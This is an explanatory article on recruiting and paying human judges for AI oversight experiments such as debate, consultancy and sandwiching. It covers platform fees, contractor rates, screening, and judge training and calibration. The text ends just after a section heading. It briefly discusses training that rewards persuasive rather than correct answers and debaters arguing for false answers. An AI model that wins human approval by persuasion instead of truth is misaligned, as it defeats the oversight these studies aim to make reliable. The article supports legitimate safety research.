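# The cost and logistics of recruiting expert human judges for AI oversight experiments

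## Why do oversight experiments need human judges, and which participants must be experts?

An AI oversight experiment tests whether people can correctly judge answers from a system that knows more about the question than they do. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Companies train their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answers they rated highly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) traces the oversight of today's systems back to human judgement. Relying on that judgement works while the raters can tell a right answer from one that merely looks right. *When does debate help a weak judge* compares training with raters who can't do this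 to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. The expert is then rewarded for being persuasive, whether or not the work is correct.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, and nearly all of them rely on the assumption that a person with a certain kind of help will usually reach the truth. Testing that assumption requires human participants. Some can be almost anyone, but others must have years of specialist training, and most of the difficulty of running these studies comes from needing those experts.

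### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge decides which answer is correct, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that honest argument becomes the winning strategy. In some experiments, people act as the debaters as well as the judge.

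Consultancy is the usual comparison. A single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most studies the experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half the time, so the judge gains nothing by just agreeing. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

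One complete debate or consultancy is a session, and it ends in a judgment, the judge's final decision on one question. For an example, take a sample question from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. The question asks what a character named Russell fears most. The correct option is being lost and alone, and one of the wrong options is losing his mind. Under the rules that Michael and colleagues used, a debate on it would run like this:

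1. Both debaters have read the story. The judge has not. The judge sees the question and the two options, and writes down a starting probability for each, most likely near 50%.
2. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's. Each gets 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation from the story. The software highlights real quotes, so the judge knows that at least those words are genuine.
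3. The judge replies, perhaps asking what happens just before a quoted line, and revises the probabilities.
4. Debater A answers, then debater B. The judge sees the two replies only once both are in, because a dishonest debater often takes longer to write.
5. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or stops, and the current probabilities become the judgment.

The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who stops after two extra rounds with 80% on one answer scores −0.42 if that answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong. Over many sessions, judges do best by reporting their true confidence and stopping when they expect to learn too little from another round to justify the penalty. A consultancy on the same question has only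 one adviser, who gets twice the space of a single debater and is randomly assigned an answer to defend.

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching to study how people with less knowledge than a model can get its best advice, and how they can tell they have succeeded. The starting example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had absorbed more about symptoms and remedies than the average person on an internet forum, but it did not reliably give the best advice it could. Sandwiching uses tasks where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group, with help from the model, tries to match the judgments of the more capable group. For example, people who cannot code might try to match software engineers, or people with one language and a dictionary might try to match fluent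 bilinguals at translation.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment built on the proposal and set out its rules. The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of roles to people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification for it.

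Sandwiching and debate can be used together, because sandwiching defines who takes part in the experiment and what counts as success, and debate is one technique the non-experts might use to succeed.

### The early case for experiments on people

The 2018 debate proposal treated the judge as limited but free of error, and said it would take significant research to learn whether debate works with human judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is devoted to that question.

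"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argues that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Judges who can follow arguments they could never have produced will reach answers beyond their unaided ability, but judges who welcome anything that flatters their prejudices will become more prejudiced, because the debaters will learn to supply it. The paper therefore suggests that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. It presents this only as an intuition and leaves open which side of the threshold people fall on, a question that progress in machine learning cannot settle. Its open questions include how well untrained people judge, whether anyone can identify good judges in advance, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it.

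AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play every part. Models can now debate, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and for the consultant. Experiments still need human judges, however. Some researchers replace them with language models, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but a model's verdicts are at best indirect evidence about whether people are good enough judges.

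The 2019 paper also lists requirements for a useful experiment, which help explain why these studies are awkward to run. The experimenters must know the true answer without the judge knowing it, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge still needs some facts to check. A complete proof must not fit inside the debate, because that would leave nothing to argue about. A debater's tone and timing must not give away the lie. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result, and ideally the task should resemble real work.

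Artificial tasks meet most of these conditions easily. Irving and Askell built one in which two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the picture, but each debater reveals a single pixel of it at the end. For a more realistic test, they suggested having two domain experts, people with professional or comparable training in a subject, debate in front of a layperson. They expected such debaters to be difficult or expensive to find, and suggested spending more money, attracting volunteers, or counting knowledge of football or cricket as expertise. They also thought that few specialists outside law, politics and philosophy have any practice in building a coherent false case, a problem that money does not fix, because specialists spend their careers trying to get things right.

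### Four jobs, and who can do them

Most published debate studies deliberately use non-expert judges. An oncologist who judges a debate about a cancer treatment may already know the answer, in which case the session measures the oncologist's knowledge instead of what the debate adds. For this reason, Carro and colleagues recruit people from outside the relevant fields and ask about scientific developments that few members of the public have heard of. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a study of debates over COVID-19 and climate change, recruits judges for their mainstream or sceptical beliefs, not their training. Non-expert judges must still meet some requirements, and Bowman and colleagues specify participants who understand the task and want to get it right, but who lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it reliably alone.

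The **expert debater or adviser** has to know more than the judge, but how much more depends on the material. For a question about a short story, it is enough to have read the story, and skill in argument matters more than a degree. For a question about organic chemistry, a human debater has to be a chemist. Capable models have removed much of the need for human experts in this role, because a model can now argue either side of a chemistry question, so researchers don't have to recruit two chemists, one of them willing to defend the wrong answer.

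To tell whether a judge was right, researchers need an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct. In specialised subjects, only a domain expert can write the key, and a careful study has a second expert check it. According to Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, people with PhD-level training in chemistry, biology or physics wrote the questions for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Someone else in the same subfield then had to be able to answer each question, and specialists from other sciences had to find it hard even with a web search and tens of minutes. Each question therefore required at least two people from one narrow subfield, in addition to the judges for the oversight experiment.

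A list of right answers is not enough for some purposes, because a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason and still score as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides long solutions in which experts confirm the reasoning or mark the specific error, in subjects including medicine, mathematics and coding. The paper describes such labels as expensive and slow to produce, which is why most studies label solutions only as right or wrong.

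Bowman and colleagues avoided the expense of expert evaluators by using exam questions with published answers. They presented this as a relaxation of Cotra's design. Without experts, however, researchers cannot measure how well an expert would have done with the same model. The approach also limits a study to questions that somebody has already paid to have answered.

Scalable oversight is meant to let expert judges supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for the challenge of combining people and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts. A milder form of this problem is already routine. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) had experience with Python, but some of the programs required other knowledge they lacked. Expertise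 depends on the question, so the same reviewer may be an expert on some tasks and not on others.

Most studies do not recruit anyone for this last job and use the non-expert judge as a stand-in. The *NYU code debates update postmortem* justifies this on the grounds that if people who know nothing about programming can answer coding questions correctly by listening to two models debate, that is decent evidence that human experts could supervise an AI that understands things no human does.

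This argument relies on an analogy, and it isn't obvious how far the analogy holds. A programmer looking at code beyond their grasp still knows which claims can be checked and what a suspicious gap looks like, while a non-programmer doesn't, which would make lay judges a pessimistic test. But training in a subject may not make anyone a better judge of arguments, and Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts, so lay judges could also be an optimistic test. Cotra took the hopeful view that if the same tools work across several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for them to fail once the model passes the best humans, provided that the experts' knowledge hasn't been built into the tools. Checking that the tools work at several levels of ability requires both specialists and laypeople as judges.

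### Two ways to create an expertise gap

All these designs need an expertise gap, a difference in knowledge between the judge and the debaters or adviser. The cheap way to create one is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read a short story that the judge does not, which makes them the experts for that session.

QuALITY suits this trick well, though Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test how well language models read long documents. A writer reads the whole text, typically several thousand words, and composes ten questions with four options each. Three or five other people then read the whole text without a time limit and answer the questions. A question is kept only if most of these readers agree on the answer and find the wording clear. Five more people get 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text, and if most of them fail where the careful readers succeeded,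 the question counts as hard. This work takes patience and good English but no degree in the subject, because the questions are about what happens in the story. Most of the texts are old science fiction, so a judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. The same person can also debate one story and judge another.

A time limit has a similar effect. Bowman and colleagues let participants see the story but gave them only five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A commenter on Cotra's post had similarly suggested taking people who could do the task and denying them the time or some of the facts.

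The method's weakness is that the judge lacks only access to the story, and could close the knowledge gap within half an hour by reading it. Bowman noted that debaters can also close the gap in a long enough session, by quoting until the judge has effectively read the whole story, and that experimenters have to keep judges off the internet, where the stories are freely available. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success on tasks made difficult by artificially limiting information will carry over to harder, more realistic problems. That doubt seems fair, but hidden-story studies still have value because they test whether a judge can weigh selective evidence from two interested parties. They are much less informative about judges who have all the evidence and cannot understand it.

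In medicine, law and programming, the gap between laypeople and experts normally stays just as wide when the layperson has the full pathology report or source code. Experiments that study this gap can still use laypeople as judges, and they have little need for expert debaters if models do the debating, but they need experts to write the answer key. Irving and Askell give the example of whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice. Answering that takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, so even one question may need more than one specialist. Even with the right experts, the key only records what they agree on, which Irving and Askell accepted as approximate truth and good enough for an informative experiment.

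## What does an hour of a judge's time cost?

A lay judge usually costs a researcher $12 to $20 an hour. Specialists cost from $8 to several hundred dollars an hour, and expertise explains only part of that range. A PhD student may work for a fellow researcher for little pay, while an AI company's contractor offers $60 or more for the same hour.

### Members of the public

Many recent studies recruit lay participants through Prolific, a platform where people take part in online research for money. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying at least $12 (£9) an hour and sets a minimum of $8 (£6). Debate experiments tend to pay more than the recommended rate. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* earned about $16 an hour, and a debate took them around 11 minutes, so one judgment cost roughly $3. Participants in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised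 by Cognitive Biases* (2026) read a debate about which character in a story was the culprit. They received $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, and a 50-cent bonus if they sided with the debater who accused the right person.

Carro and colleagues changed their rates as they learned how long the tasks took, and to get people to arrive on time for sessions that needed several judges at once. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and between £16.93 and £19.63 for the two kinds of single-judge debate. This slightly complicates the comparison between the two protocols, because better-paid judges may also be more careful. The gap could equally come from debate judges finishing sooner than expected, which would raise their average hourly pay without anyone offering them more.

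Most of these hourly figures come from dividing a fixed payment by an estimated time, and the estimates are often wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the blame when an AI system causes harm. Twelve pilot participants took a median of 35 minutes and 37 seconds, so the researchers allowed 40 minutes and offered $10, or $15 an hour. The main group took a median of 48 minutes and 18 seconds, which lowered the rate to $12.42 an hour (10 × 60/48.3). The researchers could not correct this by raising the base payment, because Prolific does not allow that afterwards if the payment already exceeds its recommended rate.

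*ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents obey websites' rules, paid participants in its human baseline a flat $9 for a task of 20 to 40 minutes and reports this as $12 an hour. But $9 works out to $27 an hour for someone who takes 20 minutes and $13.50 for someone who takes 40. The reported rate would be right only if the task took 45 minutes. Where a study gives both the payment and the median time, calculating the hourly rate from them is safer than copying the reported figure.

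Bonuses also affect the hourly rate. The two experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) paid $5 for about 25 minutes and $4 for about 12, or $12 and $20 an hour. Everyone who finished also got a bonus, $1 in the first experiment and 50 cents in the second, which raised the rates to $14.40 and $22.50. Base pay was much lower in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), an economics experiment on overconfidence. It offered £3 for 25 minutes, or £7.20 an hour, which is above Prolific's minimum but below its recommendation. Half the participants could expect a bonus, which brought average earnings to £13.20 an hour. The extra £6 an hour is £2.50 per person over 25 minutes, so each recipient must have received about £5, more than the base payment.

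### Specialists in published studies

Vetted generalists fall between the public and the specialists. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) paid them $35 an hour in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

Professionals need not cost much more than that if the task is short and the definition of expertise is loose. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, recruited finance and business professionals through an expert panel to compare AI-written company briefings. Each person received $15 for reviewing ten sets of three briefings. That is $1.50 per comparison, or $30 to $45 an hour if the task takes 20 to 30 minutes. The Microsoft team wanted people who regularly read or write such documents, but did not require deep knowledge of accounting or valuation. A study that needed an answer key for hard accounting questions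 would need experts with that knowledge, and would probably have to pay more.

For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) paid thirteen computer science undergraduates £18.60 an hour to debate British politics against each other and against language models. Each worked five hours and earned £93. Prolific participants with some higher education then compared excerpts from the debates for an average of £11.49 an hour. Debating paid about 60% more per hour than judging, although the debaters were not experts in the subject, and some told the researchers they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions.

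Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid the lowest expert rate, $8 each for about an hour, to evaluate *InsightRAG*, a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. Their evaluators were PhD students with expertise related to the topics, who checked whether papers were relevant, compared the system's surveys with a rival's and gave interviews. Prolific's minimum hourly rate is also $8, whether or not the participant has a degree.

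The paper doesn't report why students with years of training accepted this pay, but some reasons are easy to guess. An hour is a small favour, PhD students depend on similar favours for their own studies, and a tool that organises a research field is interesting to people who have to read its literature. Several of the experts said they could imagine using the system when entering a new area. Local wages may matter too, but the paper doesn't report where the participants lived.

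Other studies are more open about offering something besides money. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) asked researchers to carry out a research project within three months, to compare ideas from people with ideas from language models. They received $20 an hour and $600 on completion, so somebody who worked 100 hours would average $26 an hour. They could also keep the project and develop it into their own paper, and a publication may well be worth more to an academic than the fee.

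This kind of goodwill is hard to rely on in oversight experiments, because judges don't get a paper out of judging a debate or checking the fortieth chemistry question in an answer key. A researcher can ask a colleague for one hour at a token rate, but probably not for twenty.

| Study | Year | Participants | Payment and time | Hourly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* | 2025 | Public, Prolific | £3 for 25 min, bonus for about half | £7.20; £13.20 on average with bonus |
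| *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* | 2026 | Public, Prolific | $10, median 48.3 min | $12.42 before bonuses |
| *ScrapeBench* | 2026 | Public, Prolific, US | $9 for 20–40 min | $13.50–$27 |
| *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, first experiment | 2026 | Public, Prolific | $5 + $1 for 25 min | $14.40 |
| Same, second experiment | 2026 | Public, Prolific | $4 + $0.50 for 12 min | $22.50 |
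| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 2025 | Lay debate judges | Reported as hourly | About $16 |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | 2026 | Lay debate judges, Prolific | $4.50 for 15 min, $0.50 if correct | $18; $20 if correct |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Lay judges, Prolific | Varied by condition | £10.40–£19.63 |
| Robinson and colleagues, annotators | 2026 | Public with some higher education, Prolific | Reported as hourly | £11.49 |
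| Robinson and colleagues, debaters | 2026 | Undergraduates | £93 for 5 hours | £18.60 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Vetted generalists | Reported as hourly | $35 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2026 | PhD students | $8 for about 1 hour | $8 |
| *The Ideation-Execution Gap* | 2025 | Published researchers | $20 an hour + $600 | $26 over 100 hours |
| Ling and colleagues | 2026 | Finance and business professionals | $15 for 20–30 min | $30–$45 |

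### What contractor firms offer the same people

AI companies hire specialists through firms that recruit them as contractors to write questions, grade answers and correct models. In early 2026, one of the largest of these firms, Mercor, advertised hourly rates on its site of $100 to $200 for emergency physicians, $100 for management consultants, $70 to $110 for software engineers, $70 to $80 for finance experts, and $60 to $70 for people with PhDs in biology or the social sciences. The site listed 100 biology PhDs as recently hired, so people do take the work at these rates.

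By the autumn some offers were much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of an earlier Bloomberg article, the contractor firm Surge AI offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000 an hour. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) takes its title from rates like these. They are a poor guide to what an answer key would cost, because oversight studies don't need venture capitalists.

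Typical rates are more useful, and they depend heavily on the firm. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from the firms' public job boards. In early December 2026, the median for medicine and nursing was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Firms' medians ranged from $20 to $141 for law, from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting, and from $30 to $110 for software. These figures cover every country, so part of the spread reflects where each firm hires. Among jobs open to US residents, the overall median was $90 for mathematics and science, and also $90 for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and AI safety work.

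These are advertised rates, and a contractor's income may be lower. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with either a master's degree or a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience. The work takes 10 to 20 hours a week, and Mercor can shorten a project or end it early. Some of the hourly rate presumably compensates for this insecurity. A half-hour survey requires much less commitment, which may be why Ling and colleagues could pay finance professionals about half Mercor's rate.

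The gap remains large even with that allowance. Mercor's rate for a biology PhD is about eight times what the PhD students in Lin's study received, and its generalists earn at least $15 an hour more than Khan's did.

### Platform fees

The cost of a judge's time includes the recruitment platform's fee as well as the judge's pay. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the platform adds a third of participants' pay for universities and non-profits, and 42.857% for companies. These fees make up 25% and 30% of the total bill. If participants receive $70, a university spends $93.33 and a company spends $100.

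A rival platform, Connect, charges academics less. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists its fees since January 2025 as 25% of pay for academics and non-profits and 40% for everyone else. An hour at $12 costs a university $16 on Prolific and $15 on Connect, and costs a company $17.14 on Prolific and $16.80 on Connect. Because the fees are percentages, they rise with pay. Raising pay from $12 to $18 an hour costs a university on Prolific an extra $8, of which the participant gets $6.

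*ScrapeBench* paid each group of 30 people a total of $270, plus $90 in fees at the academic rate. Its six groups therefore cost $2,160, a quarter of which went to the platform. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* had a total budget of $3,000. Paying 200 people $10 each took $2,000, and the one-third fee added $667, which left about $333 for bonuses and the fees on them.

Researchers can easily forget the platform fee when planning a study. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes paying about 750 people on Prolific $12 to $15 each for an hour-long experiment. The budget is $9,000 to $11,250 for participants and $11,000 to $15,000 in total, including facilitators and computing, but it doesn't list a platform fee. At the academic rate, the fee would add $3,000 to $3,750, which is more than the amount budgeted for facilitators.

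Contractor firms need a margin, so a specialist's advertised rate is the minimum an AI company pays for that person's time.

### What each kind of payment rewards

Most lay judges receive a fixed sum per task, which makes budgeting simple but rewards finishing quickly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a judge who reads carefully for 15 minutes and chooses correctly earns $5, or $20 an hour. A judge who could skim for five minutes and pick a side at random would earn $4.75 on average, or $57 an hour. The 50-cent bonus for a correct choice is far too small to remove the incentive to rush, so the experimenters set a minimum viewing time for each turn of the debate and threw out the results of people who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a check on the story.

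A fixed sum also leaves participants unpaid for the extra time when a task runs long, as the mock jurors found. With hourly pay, the researcher pays for that time and participants gain nothing by rushing, though they have a reason to work slowly. Hourly pay suits sessions whose length the experimenter controls, such as the debates between Robinson's students, which had a 30-minute limit. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* had no such control over a three-month project, and its $600 completion bonus gave participants a reason to finish as well as to log hours.

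Accuracy bonuses come closest to paying for what an oversight experiment measures, provided that they are large enough to notice. The second group in *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 for each question. But the experimenter needs a reliable answer key before paying anyone, and an error in the key costs a judge money. A bonus also gives judges a reason to look up the answer with a search engine or another AI system. And it rewards only the final choice. A judge who is 55% sure earns the same bonus for a correct answer as one who is 95% sure, so neither has a financial reason to report their confidence honestly. Paying by a scoring rule like the one Michael and colleagues used would give them a reason, but a logarithmic rule is hard to explain to someone who has signed up for only 15 minutes.

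GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, used bonuses to improve its answer key. Question writers earned more when other experts in their field reached the same answer, and also when skilled people from outside the field got it wrong. The first bonus discourages ambiguous or mistaken questions, and the second discourages easy ones. They work best together because a badly worded question could fool the outsiders, but it would probably fool the experts too and lose the writer the first bonus. The people who checked the questions also earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try seriously. This approach suits subjects where experts can agree on one answer, so it would work less well in law or policy, where a good question may divide them.

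Researchers sometimes promise a bonus based on quality and then pay the same amount to everyone who completes the work, as in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In that study, the payment came well after the task, so it could not have affected how people behaved. Paying everyone saves the expense of grading, and no participant loses money. It would be a bad idea with judges who return for dozens of sessions, since they would soon notice that careless work earned the same bonus.

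The overconfidence experiment used a competitive version, in which one possible rule paid the bonus to people who scored above the median. Such a rule fixes the total cost in advance, because only about half can win. But a debate judge who expects to finish in the bottom half has little reason to try, and those are the judges whose errors an oversight study most needs to understand.

### Has demand from AI companies changed the price for academics?

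There seems to be no published record of what academics paid the same kind of expert for the same work before and after AI companies began hiring at scale. The available evidence is indirect and conflicting.

Oversight studies compete with AI companies for the same experts. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that AI companies' demand for lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade model answers has raised sales at the firms that supply them. Mercor, one of those firms, advertises on jobRxiv, a job board run by scientists for scientists. Its *Mathematics Domain Expert* listing is for senior mathematicians to write reference proofs and review models' reasoning, which is close to writing an answer key. A mathematician who can sell those hours has less reason to give them to an oversight study, and a better outside offer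 usually raises the price of an expert's time.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Prolific reached $350 million in annualised revenue in April 2026 as its business moved from academic studies towards AI evaluation and training. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of its participants. This could help academics, because universities can recruit from a pool of specialists that AI companies' money helped to build. But they could also have to compete for those specialists with customers who pay them more and pay the platform a higher fee.

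Pay for ordinary participants shows little sign of an increase. The 2025 overconfidence study cites the same recommended rate of £9 and minimum of £6 that Prolific gives now, and the mock-juror study still cites a recommendation of $12 in November 2026. Recommended rates are not market prices, but the table doesn't show a clear rise in lay judges' pay between the two years either.

Expert pay is harder to interpret. Lin's PhD students accepted $8 and Ling's finance professionals accepted $30 to $45 in the same autumn that recruiters were offering lawyers $400. Some academics and companies can evidently still get experts cheaply for short tasks. However, published studies report only the offers that people accepted. If a group offers chemists $40 an hour and nobody replies, it changes the question or uses a language model instead, and the failed offer goes unreported.

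The clearest effect so far may be on what an academic budget can buy, even if academics' own rates have not moved. The University of Amsterdam's *prolific proposals connecting minds 2026* (2026) let teams of at least three psychologists apply for about €1,000 in participant payments, with the platform fee already covered. That would pay for roughly a hundred hours of lay judges at the recommended rate, or about two working days from one biologist at Mercor's rates.

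## Where do researchers find judges, and how do they check them?

Researchers can recruit judges from a large online platform, hire people a firm has already vetted, or approach candidates themselves. The best choice depends on how rare suitable judges are and how much checking the researchers can do. A platform quickly supplies hundreds of strangers, but the researchers then have to work out which are suitable. Researchers who email a particular scientist already know who that person is, but most studies need several scientists, and each has to agree to take part.

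### Online platforms

Prolific suits studies that need many lay judges, or lay judges with a particular background or opinion. Its participants have already answered questions about themselves, and researchers can use those answers to choose whom to invite.

These filters still leave a lot of work, as the recruitment for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* illustrates. The researchers needed equal numbers of judges who accepted and rejected the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Through Prolific they selected US residents with good English who had said they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. That left 39,736 eligible people, and the researchers narrowed them down in four stages:

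1. They paid 650 people to complete a survey about their background, their politics, and their views on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. The median time was 9.5 minutes.
2. They shortlisted 158 people who gave clear and consistent answers, while keeping a demographic balance.
3. They checked how long these people had taken and how thorough their answers were, and kept 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.
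4. All 68 took part in consultancy sessions. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring judges who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

The screening cost $1,973.33 ($1,480 in payments and $493.33 in platform fees), or about $29 for each of the 68 judges. At about $3 each before fees, the 896 usable sessions that followed would have cost roughly $3,500 with fees. On that estimate, more than a third of participant spending went to screening. A study that accepts any adult who speaks English avoids most of this expense.

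The fourth stage makes the results harder to interpret. Judges reached the right answer in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies, but the debate judges were hand-picked from the consultancy group and had already practised on similar claims. Before hearing any arguments, judges were right in 63.2% of debate sessions and 61.4% of consultancy sessions, so the debate judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at following an argument, which would account for some of the ten-point gap. Randomly assigning the 68 judges to the two protocols would have avoided the problem without extra screening.

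Researchers also commonly use Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used MTurk. Recent evidence of workers secretly using AI makes MTurk hard to recommend for judging experiments.

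### Hiring a vetted pool

A referral-based firm finds workers through people it already knows and vets them before a researcher meets them. Such firms suit studies that need the same judges for weeks, because judges have to learn the rules and researchers need to trust their work.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) give the fullest published account of such a recruitment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their hidden-story experiment, language models were the debaters and consultants. They hired 30 judges through a firm called Pareto and relied on its referrals and vetting to establish that the judges were fluent in English and had strong general reasoning skills. They paid the judges $35 an hour for all their work, including training.

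Training took a week. Each worker answered 24 questions, six under each of four protocols: static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy. The judge reads a finished transcript in the static versions and can ask questions along the way in the interactive ones. The software showed the correct answer after each judgment so that workers could learn from their mistakes. The training questions were easy ones about magazine articles, while the main experiment used hard ones about science fiction stories. The researchers used different questions because they wanted to know whether judges trained on easy questions with known answers could handle hard questions without known answers.

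Filtering took another week. Workers answered 24 hard questions, again divided equally between the protocols, but this time the software did not reveal the answers. Khan and colleagues measured how often each worker agreed with the group's consensus and rated each worker's written explanations as high, medium or low in quality. They did not select workers by accuracy, because someone overseeing a system that knows more than they do would have no answer key for choosing judges. They removed workers who were in the bottom quarter for agreement or whose explanations were rated low, which left 21 judges. When they checked the answers afterwards, ranking the workers by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

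Agreement worked as a substitute for accuracy here because most workers were right most of the time. On a question that misleads most people, the same method would penalise the few who answered correctly. Before filtering judges this way on harder material, researchers would need at least a small answer key to check that the consensus is usually correct.

**Confidence needed separate training.** Judges gave the probability that each answer was correct, from 5% to 95% in steps of five points, excluding 50%. In the training week, the software also showed them a score based on a quadratic scoring rule, which is meant to reward honest probabilities. In its standard form, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. If a judge thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 ×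 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 95% gives 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27, so exaggerating makes the score worse on average.

Many judges instead thought they would maximise their score by being as confident as possible every time. The researchers removed the score, told judges directly to match their confidence to their chance of being right, and paid them to play an online calibration game for one to two hours. For static debates, about 65% of judgments were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the game contributed.

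**The main experiments used all 21 judges.** They first worked through seven smaller trials, which the researchers used to improve the setup, and then a final set of 47 questions. Different judges saw the same question under different protocols, in a random order, and each got a freshly generated transcript. Judges had to explain every judgment in writing. The researchers randomly chose which side each consultant argued, without balancing the sides for each judge. If the sides had been balanced, a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row could have guessed that the next ones were more likely to be lying.

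In the final set, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Asking questions during a debate made no difference to accuracy. The work took over a thousand hours of judges' time, or at least $35,000 in pay. The final results come from 953 judgments, while training and filtering alone would have taken 1,440 if all 30 workers had finished both weeks.

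The researchers then read the transcript and explanation for every wrong judgment in the final set. In 67% of the wrong debate judgments, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence in 25%, and had clicked the wrong answer in 4%. Since 12% of debate judgments were wrong, inattention contributed to a wrong judgment in about 3% of all debates. That is a low rate for repetitive reading work, and it suggests that the two weeks of preparation were worthwhile. However, the 88% accuracy comes from carefully selected judges who had been practising for weeks, and a new group from Prolific might do worse.

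Keeping the same judges also limited the number of usable questions, because people remember what they have read. A language model can judge the same question many times, but Khan and colleagues could use each story only once with their human judges. After they also removed easy and ambiguous questions, only 200 remained for all the human experiments. A long-running pool of judges therefore needs many questions as well as a large budget for pay.

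### Finding specialists

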